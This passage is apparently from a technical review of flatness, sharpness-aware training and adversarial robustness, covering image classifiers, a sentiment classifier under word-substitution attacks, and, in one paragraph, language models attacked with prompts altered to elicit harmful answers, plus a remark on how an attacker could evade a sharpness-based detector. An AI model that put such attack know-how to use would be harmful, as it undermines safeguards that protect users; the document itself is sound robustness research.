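To tell these apart, they trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average predictions on the original and altered images. A score of 1 means the two predictions differ as much as those for ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the copies' average prediction barely changed, so the attack probably found a bug.

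At ℓ∞ 1/255 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of the successful attacks on the SGD-trained network scored below 0.1, compared with 27.8% for SAM. If every error counts as a successful attack, these shares and the robust accuracies imply about 22 bugs per hundred images with SGD and 6 with SAM. Other successful attacks rose from about 12 to 15, so by this rough count SAM's entire gain came from removing bugs.

A second experiment measured the smallest change that altered the shared features enough to fool the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ∞ size of this change was 0.013 (about 3/255) with both SGD and SAM, and 0.051 (about 13/255) with adversarial training. This fits the collapse in SAM's robust accuracy between 1/255 and 5/255. Removing blind spots no longer helps much once perturbations are large enough to alter the shared features.

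The way the copies were trained could also explain both results. The copies of a SAM-trained network were also trained with SAM, and such networks have unusually similar input gradients. An attack on one is therefore more likely to affect the others, which would lower the apparent number of bugs even if SAM removed none. The second experiment used the copies' gradients to construct the attack, so greater similarity would make the attack more effective against the SAM-trained network and could hide an improvement in its features. Using SGD-trained copies for both networks would make the comparison fairer.

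### Segmentation and text

Zhang and colleagues also tested SAM on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the area of their union and averages the result over classes. The table gives scores on two datasets. The attack is PGD at ℓ∞ 1/255, and the SAM results use the radius that scored best under that attack.

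| Training | Stanford Background, clean | Stanford Background, attacked | VOC2012, clean | VOC2012, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 64.0 | 57.3 | 66.9 | 37.7 |
| SAM | 64.8 | 58.7 | 68.6 | 40.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 59.9 | 59.0 | 50.8 | 50.2 |

SAM improved results under attack by 1.4 and 2.7 points, only slightly more than it did on clean images. On Stanford Background, it nearly matched adversarial training under attack and was clearly better on clean images. On VOC2012, it was almost 10 points worse than adversarial training under attack and 18 points better on clean images.

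For text, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attacks changed words in a review to try to flip the predicted sentiment. With AdamW alone, a particle swarm optimisation attack succeeded 22.7% of the time, and adding SAM reduced this to 17.1%. A genetic algorithm succeeded 84.1% of the time without SAM and 74.5% with it. Clean accuracy was about the same, at 84.4% and 84.6%. Both models used AdamW as the base optimiser, so the difference between SGD and Adam cannot account for the gain.

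In these experiments, adversarial training simply meant adding altered reviews to the training set. It helped most against the attack that had produced those reviews. Training on reviews from the genetic algorithm cut that attack's success rate to 71.7%, slightly lower than with SAM, but left the particle swarm attack's at 22.1%. Training on particle swarm reviews cut that attack's success rate to 16.9% but raised the genetic algorithm's to 86.8%. SAM does not require choosing an attack in advance, which may be useful when the attacker's method is unknown. However, the genetic algorithm succeeded against the SAM-trained model three times in four.

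### Common corruptions

CIFAR-10-C is a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with noise, blur, fog and other common, non-adversarial corruptions added at five levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues tested models on 1,000 randomly chosen images with nine of these corruptions at the middle level. Average accuracy was 34.9% with SGD and 29.6% with Adam. SAM scored below SGD at all four radii tested, with averages from 32.0% to 33.9% (32.6% at ρ = 0.3). Two variants of SAM did slightly better than SGD. Adaptive SAM, which scales the ascent step by the size of each weight, averaged 36.7%, and ESAM, which needs less computation than SAM, averaged 36.3%.

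These differences are small, since an accuracy near 35% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The accuracies are also suspiciously low overall. The network trained adversarially at ℓ∞ 8/255 classified 84.5% of clean images correctly but only 16.1% of brightened ones. A fault in how the test prepared the images seems more likely than such high sensitivity to brightness.

A fuller test gave the opposite result. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) used 19 corruptions at all five levels, again with an 18-layer residual network.

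| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C, SGD | CIFAR-10-C, SAM | CIFAR-100-C, SGD | CIFAR-100-C, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 51.1% | 53.7% | 22.4% | 25.6% |
| Blur | 71.9% | 75.9% | 47.5% | 51.1% |
| Weather | 85.2% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 58.8% |
| Digital | 85.9% | 86.5% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Overall | 74.8% | 76.6% | 48.1% | 51.5% |

This is the better evidence because its coverage is wider and its accuracy levels are more plausible. SAM's overall gains of 1.8 and 3.4 points are modest and not much larger than the gains it often brings in clean accuracy, so they may reflect better classification in general rather than a specific tolerance of corruption.

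Corruptions matter especially for small devices, which often run pruned networks, those with most of their weights removed. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ueno, Hayashi and Kato, 2026) argues that a fixed radius ρ becomes too weak as pruning proceeds, because SAM can perturb only the weights that remain. If a fraction s of the weights is gone, the average change per original weight shrinks to about √(1 − s) times its previous size. The paper's method therefore divides ρ by √(1 − s), which makes it about 3.2 times larger when 90% of the weights are gone.

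They combined this rule with a new way of choosing which weights to remove. On a 100-class version of ImageNet with common corruptions, a network with 90% of its weights removed reached 43.2% accuracy, compared with 44.6% for the unpruned network and 39.4% for an earlier pruning method. Most of the improvement came from the choice of weights. Across four pruning methods and two pruning levels, changing only the radius rule altered corruption accuracy by −0.5 to +0.8 points, in most cases within the variation between runs. Every network in the study used adaptive SAM or its new version, so the results do not show whether sharpness-aware training itself makes pruned networks more tolerant of corruption.

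## Methods that act on the input: adversarial weight perturbation and gradient penalties

SAM alone leaves a network with almost no robust accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of ℓ∞ 8/255. Methods that alter the training images or penalise the input gradient do far better at similar budgets. One of them, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), takes almost the same step in weight space as SAM, so it shows what that step adds when a network already trains on attacked images.

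### Robust overfitting

AWP addresses a problem specific to adversarial training, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called robust overfitting. Training for longer rarely harms accuracy on new images in ordinary training. But in adversarial training, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* found that robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then fell, while the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing.

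| Dataset | Attack budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The peaks are slightly too high because Rice and colleagues used the test images to find the best epoch. Smoother learning-rate schedules and larger networks did not prevent the decline. Penalties on large weights, mixup and cutout (which masks part of each image) did no better than stopping training early.

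Early stopping also made earlier progress look smaller. With it, plain adversarial training reached 56.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and altered images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same rise and fall in robust accuracy in an 18-layer residual network.

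### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, connected robust overfitting to sharpness. They moved the weights of an adversarially trained network in random directions and made new adversarial examples at every point. Earlier studies had found no clear pattern, but they had reused examples made for the original weights, which underestimates the loss. With new examples, the loss landscape stayed flat until robust accuracy peaked, then became sharper as the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images widened.

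AWP trains for flatness on the altered images. Its objective is

min over w of [ max over v of the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w + v; x + δ, y) ],

where the change v_l to each layer's weights w_l must satisfy ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖. Setting v to zero gives adversarial training, and setting δ to zero gives a version of SAM's objective. SAM's weight radius ρ is an absolute length, whereas γ is a fraction of each layer's own norm. Enlarging one layer and shrinking the next therefore has no effect on how far AWP can move the function.

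Each update has three steps:

1. Run ten steps of PGD against the current weights to make the altered images x′.
2. Compute the weight gradient on x′ and move each layer's weights uphill along it, by at most γ times their norm.
3. Compute the weight gradient on x′ at the new point w + v, return to w, and take the descent step from there: w ← w − η∇L(w + v; x′).

Steps 2 and 3 are essentially SAM's update with altered images in place of clean ones. They add little computation to ten-step adversarial training, which already computes eleven gradients per update. One more gradient should add about 9%, and Wu and colleagues measured an overhead of about 8%.

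Replacing the clean images with attacked ones changes which loss the step flattens. In the earlier two-class example, confidence flattened the cross-entropy loss, so the multiplier in the Hessian trace was only about 0.000045 at a logit of 10. If an attack lowers that logit to 0, the multiplier becomes 0.25, more than 5,000 times larger. Weights that lie in a flat region of the clean loss, the only loss SAM works on, can therefore lie in a sharp region of the loss on attacked images.

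The table gives robust accuracy for an 18-layer residual network under 20-step PGD, with and without AWP. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget is 128/255.

| Dataset and norm | Best, without AWP | Best, with AWP | Final, without AWP | Final, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.4% | 59.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.8% | 55.4% | 44.4% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.2% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 72.1% |
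| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.2% | 30.7% | 20.8% | 30.3% |

On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, AWP raised final robust accuracy by 10.3 points but peak robust accuracy by only 2.6, so about three quarters of the final gain came from preventing the decline late in training. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also attributes most of AWP's benefit to suppressing robust overfitting.

The improvement also held under AutoAttack. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy from 52.6% to 54.0% with plain adversarial training and from 53.1% to 56.2% with TRADES. Clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in both cases. AWP added only 0.5 points to a method that also trains on unlabelled images, perhaps because the extra data had already reduced overfitting.

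The direction of the weight change matters. AWP flattened the loss landscape with γ = 0.005, while random changes left the landscape and test robustness almost unchanged up to γ = 0.3. At γ = 0.6 and above, random changes flattened the landscape but made the network hard to train, and robust accuracy fell.

### Flatness of the robust loss across methods

Wu and colleagues judged flatness from plots, which can mislead. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, replaced the plots with two numerical measures. Both start from the robust loss R(w), the average loss after the worst input change within the attack budget:

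average-case sharpness = average over random v of R(w + v) − R(w)

worst-case sharpness = max over v of R(w + v) − R(w).

Stutz and colleagues call these flatness measures, but higher values mean a sharper minimum. They made new adversarial examples for each change to the weights and limited the change in each layer relative to the norm of that layer's weights, as AWP does. The limit γ was 0.5 for random changes and 0.00075 for worst-case changes. For plain adversarial training, the worst-case change raised the robust loss by 6.48 and the random change raised it by 1.21, although the limit on the random change was more than 600 times larger.

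The relative limit deals with the rescaling problem, much as adaptive sharpness does. The largest Hessian eigenvalue, by contrast, changes under rescaling. In the baseline network, scaling the weights up reduced it from 1,990 to 505, and scaling them down raised it to 7,936, but neither affected robustness. The raw eigenvalue also did not correlate with robustness across the models tested.

They then compared many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, mostly with an 18-layer residual network. The table shows a selection of these variants, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255 on 1,000 test images. The sharpness values are for the networks at the end of training.

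| Training | Robust accuracy, final | Robust accuracy, early stopping | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 37.2% | 45.4% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| With AWP | 45.7% | 46.4% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| With unlabelled images | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| With AutoAugment (stronger data augmentation) | 46.0% | 46.5% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| With Entropy-SGD (an optimiser that seeks flat regions) | 41.4% | 43.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
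| With label smoothing | 38.8% | 46.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| With SiLU (a smooth activation function) | 40.0% | 46.3% | 1.71 | 4.20 |

Across all the models, average-case sharpness correlated with the robust loss on test images at 0.85, compared with 0.54 for worst-case sharpness. This is surprising, since AWP targets the worst direction and gains nothing from random ones. Stutz and colleagues note that worst-case sharpness depends more on the choice of γ, which makes it harder to compare across methods.

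The correlation of 0.85 is with robust loss, which robust accuracy follows only loosely. Random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3, but overfitted networks reached about 4 because they were confidently wrong on many attacked images. In that range, a lower loss mostly means less confidence in wrong answers. Label smoothing, for example, nearly halved average-case sharpness but raised final robust accuracy by only 1.6 points.

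### What the correlation says about cause

Flatness and robustness were consistently related over the course of training, across different settings of a single method, and in networks that other groups had trained. The flatness of the robust loss is therefore a useful indicator of robust overfitting.

It is harder to conclude that flatness causes robustness, because each method changes several things at once. Many of them stop the network from fitting the attacked training images closely. The network misclassified 10.7% of those images after plain adversarial training, 43.1% with AWP and 43.2% with unlabelled data. A looser fit could produce both a flatter minimum and a smaller gap between training and test robustness.

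Confidence is another possible common cause. The relative limit cancels only rescalings that leave the outputs unchanged, so it does not cancel higher confidence caused by larger last-layer weights. On confidently misclassified images, higher confidence increases both the loss and its response to weight changes. Part of the correlation may therefore come from how the two quantities are defined.

Experiments that change sharpness deliberately are more informative. AWP adds only a step that perturbs the weights to increase the loss, and it raised peak robust accuracy where weight penalties and mixup did not. This supports a causal role for the perturbation, but too much flattening does harm. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, γ = 0.02 gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but robustness fell on both the training and test sets. *Robust Weight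 Perturbation for Adversarial Training* also found that large weight perturbations lowered the best robust accuracy, and suggests that tolerating them uses up capacity the network needs to resist attacks.

Some individual methods also do not fit the pattern. Entropy-SGD had the lowest average-case sharpness of the 19 training set-ups that Stutz and colleagues tabulated, but nine of the others had higher final robust accuracy. The network with SiLU activations reached a sharper minimum than the baseline but was more robust. Flatness seems to help robustness on training images carry over to test images, so it helps little if robustness on training images is low.

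### Penalising the input gradient

It is also possible to act on the input without running an attack during training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained only on natural images and minimised

a · L + b · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁,

with a = 0.8, b = 1.2 and ε = 4/255. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the input gradient's entries, and ε times that sum is, to first order, the rise in loss that an FGSM step causes. Dividing by σ = 0.225 allows for the rescaling of ImageNet pixels before they enter the network. If a and b were both 1, the objective would be a first-order approximation of the one used in adversarial training.

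Updating the weights with the penalty requires differentiating through the input gradient. Training with it therefore takes five passes through the network per batch, compared with two for standard training and eight for adversarial training with three-step PGD. The table gives ImageNet results under AutoAttack for a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, trained from a pretrained network.

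| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

The penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at 4/255 using 63% of the computation. The gap was only about half a point at 1/255, although adversarial training at a smaller budget might have widened it. Raising b to 1.4 and lowering a to 0.6 brought robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

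Small loss gradients can reflect mere confidence, but the network's accuracy under AutoAttack makes that explanation unlikely here.

The gradient penalty improves robustness much more than SAM does, but it also lowers clean accuracy. The SAM-trained ImageNet transformers described earlier kept 29.7% accuracy at ℓ∞ 0.5/255, while this network kept 72.0% at twice that perturbation size. The comparison is rough because the architectures and training recipes differ. The penalty reduced clean accuracy by 6.4 points, almost as much as adversarial training did, whereas SAM usually raises it.

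Earlier gradient penalties had done poorly on ImageNet, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the problem to the activation function. They replaced the ReLUs in a 50-layer residual network with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape.

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Rectifier | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
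| Adversarial | Rectifier | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| Adversarial | GELU | 59.3% | 32.6% |

A single unit shows why smoothness matters. The rectifier unit max(0, wx + b) has slope w when it is active and 0 when it is not. A small change to b leaves the slope unchanged unless the unit switches on or off, so gradient descent cannot use a penalty on the slope to adjust b. With GELU, the slope varies gradually with b, so it can. Even in smooth networks, performance collapsed without an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a very low initial learning rate.

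Robustness is related to where the input gradient is large, as well as to its overall size. In robust networks, the gradient is strongest near the edges of objects in the image, whereas in standard networks it tends to be stronger in flat areas. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin transformer to align its gradients with image edges, without penalizing their size. The model reached 35.0% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 4/255 and 76.8% clean accuracy.

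### Recent combinations with adversarial training

Recent studies have refined the weight perturbation. The usual theoretical argument for AWP bounds the robust generalisation gap by the average rise in robust loss when each weight is changed randomly and independently of the others. *S2O* (2026) adds the correlations between weights to the training objective. This improved robustness over both plain adversarial training and stronger variants.

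Fast adversarial training saves computation by using a single-step attack such as FGSM. It is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while staying robust to the single-step one. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this to shortcuts that only appear robust, and counters them with adversarial weight perturbations adjusted to each layer.

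*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) finds that the single-step training loss is nearly flat along the direction from the robust weights to the failed ones, so a network can drift out of the robust region with little change in that loss. The paper's remedy is to keep a running average of the weights inside the robust region and reset the network to that average. Layer-wise weight perturbation may still help by disrupting the shortcuts, but a low sharpness score on the training loss would not show that the network is safe from catastrophic overfitting.

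### The best robust accuracies

RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, lists best robust accuracies of 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100, both at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the leading results for the other two categories.

| Dataset | Attack budget | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 73.7% | 93.7% |
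| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 42.7% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% |

The ℓ2 and ImageNet figures may be slightly too high. Both come from MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the features of an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, a MeanSparse network scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so later models that aren't listed could be better.

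AWP's own entries are now well behind the leaders, at 60.0% on CIFAR-10 with extra data, 56.2% without it, and 28.9% on CIFAR-100. Much of the progress since then has come with larger networks and far more training images. The leading CIFAR-10 model used 300 million synthetic images, and the next four each used at least 50 million.

High robust accuracy still comes with lower clean accuracy. Bunzel compared robust networks with published results for standard networks of the same architecture. On average, the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, 14.0 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. Differences in training recipes account for some of these gaps, since the standard results came from other projects.

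## Why flatness protects only locally

Under cross-entropy, the loss tends to become flatter as a network's predictions become more confident. This effect made several of the comparisons above harder to interpret. Walter, Adilova and colleagues analyse it in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2025; International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026). They derive a formula for sharpness in a network's last layer and use it to bound how much a small input change can raise the loss. They conclude that flatness protects an image only within a small neighbourhood. Their experiments support this conclusion, but the bound is wrong as stated.

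### Relative sharpness in the last layer

A classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns an input x into m features φ(x), and a last layer, which multiplies the features by a weight matrix w to produce one logit for each of the k classes. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ. From here on, w means only the last-layer weights.

*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020), by Henning Petzka and colleagues, introduced a sharpness measure for a single layer that avoids the rescaling problem. Walter and colleagues use a simplified form and call it relative sharpness,

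κ = ‖w‖² · tr H,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared last-layer weights and H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to them. If the weights double and the features halve, the trace falls to a quarter and κ stays the same.

For cross-entropy, the Hessian has a simple form. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of class j is (ŷⱼ − yⱼ)φ, where yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Differentiating again with respect to the same weights gives ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ)φφᵀ, which has trace ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ)‖φ‖². Adding up the classes gives

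κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) · ‖φ(x)‖².

Relative sharpness is therefore the product of weight size, lack of confidence and feature size. The second factor is 0 when one class has all the probability, 0.5 when two classes share it equally and 0.9 when ten do. The correct label yⱼ is a constant and disappears in the second differentiation, so a confident prediction has the same relative sharpness whether it is right or wrong.

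Walter and colleagues justify their focus on one layer by arguing that the rectifiers and linear layers in a rectifier network add no curvature of their own. The Hessian for each layer's weights therefore comes from the curvature at the output, and if that curvature is zero, it is zero in every earlier layer too. The argument does not apply to transformers, because attention adds curvature. During an attack on a WideResNet, four earlier layers followed the same pattern as the last one, although the values were far higher in the earliest of them.

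### Rewriting an input change as a weight change

Walter and colleagues count an input change as harmful if it raises the loss by more than a tolerance τ, whether or not the predicted label changes. A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, because its correct class has a probability of at most one half. A guarantee with τ = 0.1 therefore rules out a label change for any image whose loss starts below 0.59.

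The next step resembles the first-layer bound, but at the other end of the network. Suppose that an input change δ moves the features from φ(x) to φ(x + δ). One can always describe this move by rotating φ(x) with an orthogonal matrix A and multiplying the result by a number Δ:

φ(x + δ) = φ(x) + ΔAφ(x).

For example, if the features change from (3, 4) to (2.6, 4.3), the difference is (−0.4, 0.3). A quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and multiplying by 0.1 gives the difference, so Δ is 0.1. Since the last layer is linear,

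wφ(x + δ) = (w + ΔwA)φ(x).

Changing the input thus has the same effect on the logits as changing the last-layer weights by ΔwA, where Δ is the length of the feature change divided by the length of the features. Let L now stand for the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, not the loss, and let r be the shortest feature length. Then Δ is at most L‖δ‖/r.

Expanding the loss in powers of Δ gives the bound

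rise in loss ≤ Δ‖w‖‖g_w‖ + ½Δ²κ + Δ³kmL³/24,

where g_w is the gradient of this image's loss with respect to w. The last term is meant to cover everything beyond second order, for inputs of length at most 1. Walter and colleagues then drop the gradient term, on the grounds that the network is at a minimum, and replace Δ with L‖δ‖/r:

rise in loss ≤ L²κ‖δ‖²/(2r²) + kmL⁶‖δ‖³/(24r³).

Lower sharpness shrinks only the first term. Even if κ is zero, the second term reaches τ at

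‖δ‖ = (r/L²) · (24τ/km)^(1/3).

With r = L = 1, ten classes, 512 features and τ = 0.1, this radius is about 0.078. Raising L to 10 shrinks it to about 0.0008, and Walter and colleagues expect L to be large in realistic networks. On this account, flattening the loss soon stops helping unless the feature extractor also becomes smoother.

### Two errors in the guarantee

Opazo (2026) showed in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that dropping the gradient term is a mistake, because the gradients for individual images can be large even at a minimum of the training loss, where they average to zero.

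Opazo's counterexample has three training examples at x = 1, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of ⅔. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss of an example labelled 1 by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the bound allows.

The omission also matters in trained networks. Opazo changed the features of 2,048 test images in five CIFAR-10 residual networks, in the direction that raised the loss fastest. When the change was 0.1% of the feature length, the missing term was typically about 11 times as large as the sharpness term. The radius calculated from sharpness alone to limit the rise in loss to 0.1 failed to do so for 24% of the image-network pairs.

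The remainder term also ignores the size of the weights, which is a mistake because the weight change ΔwA is proportional to them. Suppose the inputs have length 1 and two coordinates, which serve directly as features, and the correct class's logit exceeds the other's by 1000(0.1x₁ + x₂). At (1, 0) this margin is 100, so the loss, its gradient and κ are all practically zero. With k = m = 2 and r = L = 1, the loss should, by the formula, rise by at most 0.1 within a radius of 0.84. But at (0.98, −0.199), only 0.2 away, the margin is −101 and the loss is about 101.

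The limiting radius is therefore not a valid guarantee, even when the gradient vanishes. This strengthens the paper's main conclusion, because a network can be almost perfectly flat at an image and still misclassify an input within that radius.

Opazo's corrected bound keeps the gradient. For a feature change d,

rise in loss ≤ ‖g‖‖d‖ + D²‖d‖²/8,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. The second term allows for the highest curvature that the last layer could produce anywhere, so confidence at the original image does not reduce it. When g is zero, the guaranteed radius is √(8τ)/D, and doubling the last-layer weights halves it.

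The corrected bound held in all of Opazo's tests. It was nearly exact for tiny feature changes but typically 38 times too high for changes of 1%. Turning it into a guarantee about inputs still requires a value for L.

### Scaling the last layer

Walter and colleagues varied sharpness without retraining by multiplying the last-layer weights of trained networks by factors from 0.25 to 50. This left the feature extractor unchanged, while larger factors made the predictions more confident and usually flattened the loss. They used four convolutional architectures trained with SGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

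They then followed the loss along attack paths of 25 PGD steps with an ℓ2 budget of 0.025, only a fifth of the 32/255 used in much of the research on SAM. An unscaled ResNet-18 still classified 90.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under this attack.

Larger factors greatly reduced the typical rise in loss. For one example image, the loss rose steadily from the first step at s = 0.5, but at s = 50 it barely changed for much of the path and then rose sharply. Walter and colleagues call the flat stretch before the sharp rise a basin. Images with lower sharpness at the start tended to have wider basins, though this correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100.

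A two-class example shows why the basin widens and where it must end. Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds the other by 10. Scaling changes this difference, the logit margin, to 10s. The table gives relative sharpness, with the original ‖w‖²‖φ‖² set to 1, and how far an attack must lower the unscaled margin to produce each effect.

| Scale s | Relative sharpness | Drop that raises the loss by 0.1 | Drop that flips the label |
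|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.7 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.9 | 10 |

Between the first and last rows, relative sharpness falls about 200,000-fold, but the drop needed to flip the label stays the same. If the last layer has no bias term, scaling changes no predicted label for any input, so every image stays as far from the nearest misclassified input as before. (If there is a bias term, it must be scaled too, or some labels may change.)

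As s grows, the basin expands towards the decision boundary but cannot pass it. Beyond the boundary, scaling increases the loss. When the unscaled margin is −1, the loss rises from 1.3 at s = 1 to 50 at s = 50.

Scaling up the weights does not flatten the loss for every image. In the two-class case, relative sharpness falls only once the scaled margin exceeds about 2.4. For an image with a margin of 1, doubling the weights raises relative sharpness from 0.39 to 0.84.

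An adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the appendix helps to show whether sharpness itself determines basin width. Its Hessian trace was somewhat higher than the standard network's (about 1.0 versus 0.6), yet Walter and colleagues report basins about 20 times wider. That factor is rough because they also used an attack budget 20 times larger, but the sharper network still tolerated much larger input changes. Within a single network, low sharpness and wide basins may be linked only because images far from the decision boundary tend to have both.

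### Flat regions around adversarial examples

Stronger attacks carry images past the boundary and into another flat region. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) measured relative sharpness at every step of a ten-step PGD attack at ℓ∞ 8/255. On CIFAR-10, average sharpness in all four architectures rose until around the third step and then fell almost to zero, while the loss rose and then levelled off. On CIFAR-100, the unaltered images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attack again ended in flat ones.

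The formula for κ explains the rise and fall. In the two-class case, the confidence factor is 0.00009 at a margin of 10, 0.5 at the decision boundary and 0.00009 again at a margin of −10. κ therefore rises as the attack moves the input into the region where the network is uncertain, and falls again where the network is confidently wrong. In one of the paper's plots, the loss reaches about 40, which means that the correct class has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Because the region around such an adversarial example is flat, it probably contains many more.

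Adversarial training moved these regions farther from the original images. The 2024 paper trained WideResNets with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at 12/255. In networks trained with budgets below 4/255, sharpness rose and fell as usual but peaked later. In those trained with budgets above 5/255, the attack stayed in sharp regions throughout, but a 50-step attack at 24/255 reached flat regions in these networks too.

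The pattern was weaker in language models. Walter and colleagues attacked three models, each with about seven billion parameters, using prompts altered to produce harmful answers. Average sharpness rose and then slowly fell in Vicuna, did so less clearly in Guanaco and stayed comparatively high in Llama 2. For individual prompts, sharpness rose and fell in all three models. Walter and colleagues suspect that stronger attacks would reach flat regions more often. These models are transformers, so the measurements cover only the last layer.

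Unusually low sharpness might help detect adversarial examples. In a preliminary test on a WideResNet, a single threshold on relative sharpness separated clean from adversarial CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy. But the attacks in that test were not designed to avoid detection. During an attack, sharpness rises to a peak and then falls to nearly zero, so an attacker who knows the threshold could try to stop during the fall, at a level typical of clean images.

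### Gradient masking

Croce and Hein found that PGD can fail against a network merely because the network is very confident. This is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the network's gradients no longer lead an attacker to them. Walter and colleagues attacked versions of ResNet-18 scaled by a factor s, using ten-step PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 0% at s = 1 and 93% at s = 100, the same as on clean images. But the adversarial examples made at s = 1 fooled every scaled version.

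Walter and colleagues interpret the failed attacks as evidence that flatness in the last layer carries through to the input, but the attacks probably also failed for a numerical reason. Scaling turns a margin of 10 into 1,000, and standard floating-point precision rounds e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to zero. The input gradient is then exactly zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. A small but nonzero gradient would not stop an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. An attacker could avoid the problem by following the gradient of the difference between two logits, which scaling multiplies by s without changing its direction.

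Masking is unlikely to explain SAM's gains at small attack budgets, since those gains held under AutoAttack.

### Confidence as a confounder

Confidence affects other Hessian-based measures too. Scaling the last layer's weights by a factor s shrinks the Hessian for a correctly classified image exponentially in s. Multiplying the Hessian by any fixed power of the weight norm, as relative sharpness does, cannot offset this shrinkage.

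*Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) had already shown that networks with large weights and a low cross-entropy loss should look flat by these measures. A penalty on large weights should therefore lead to sharper solutions, even though it improves generalisation. Granziol confirmed this in models ranging from logistic regression to residual networks, and MacDonald and colleagues later found that weight decay had the same effect in ResNet-18.

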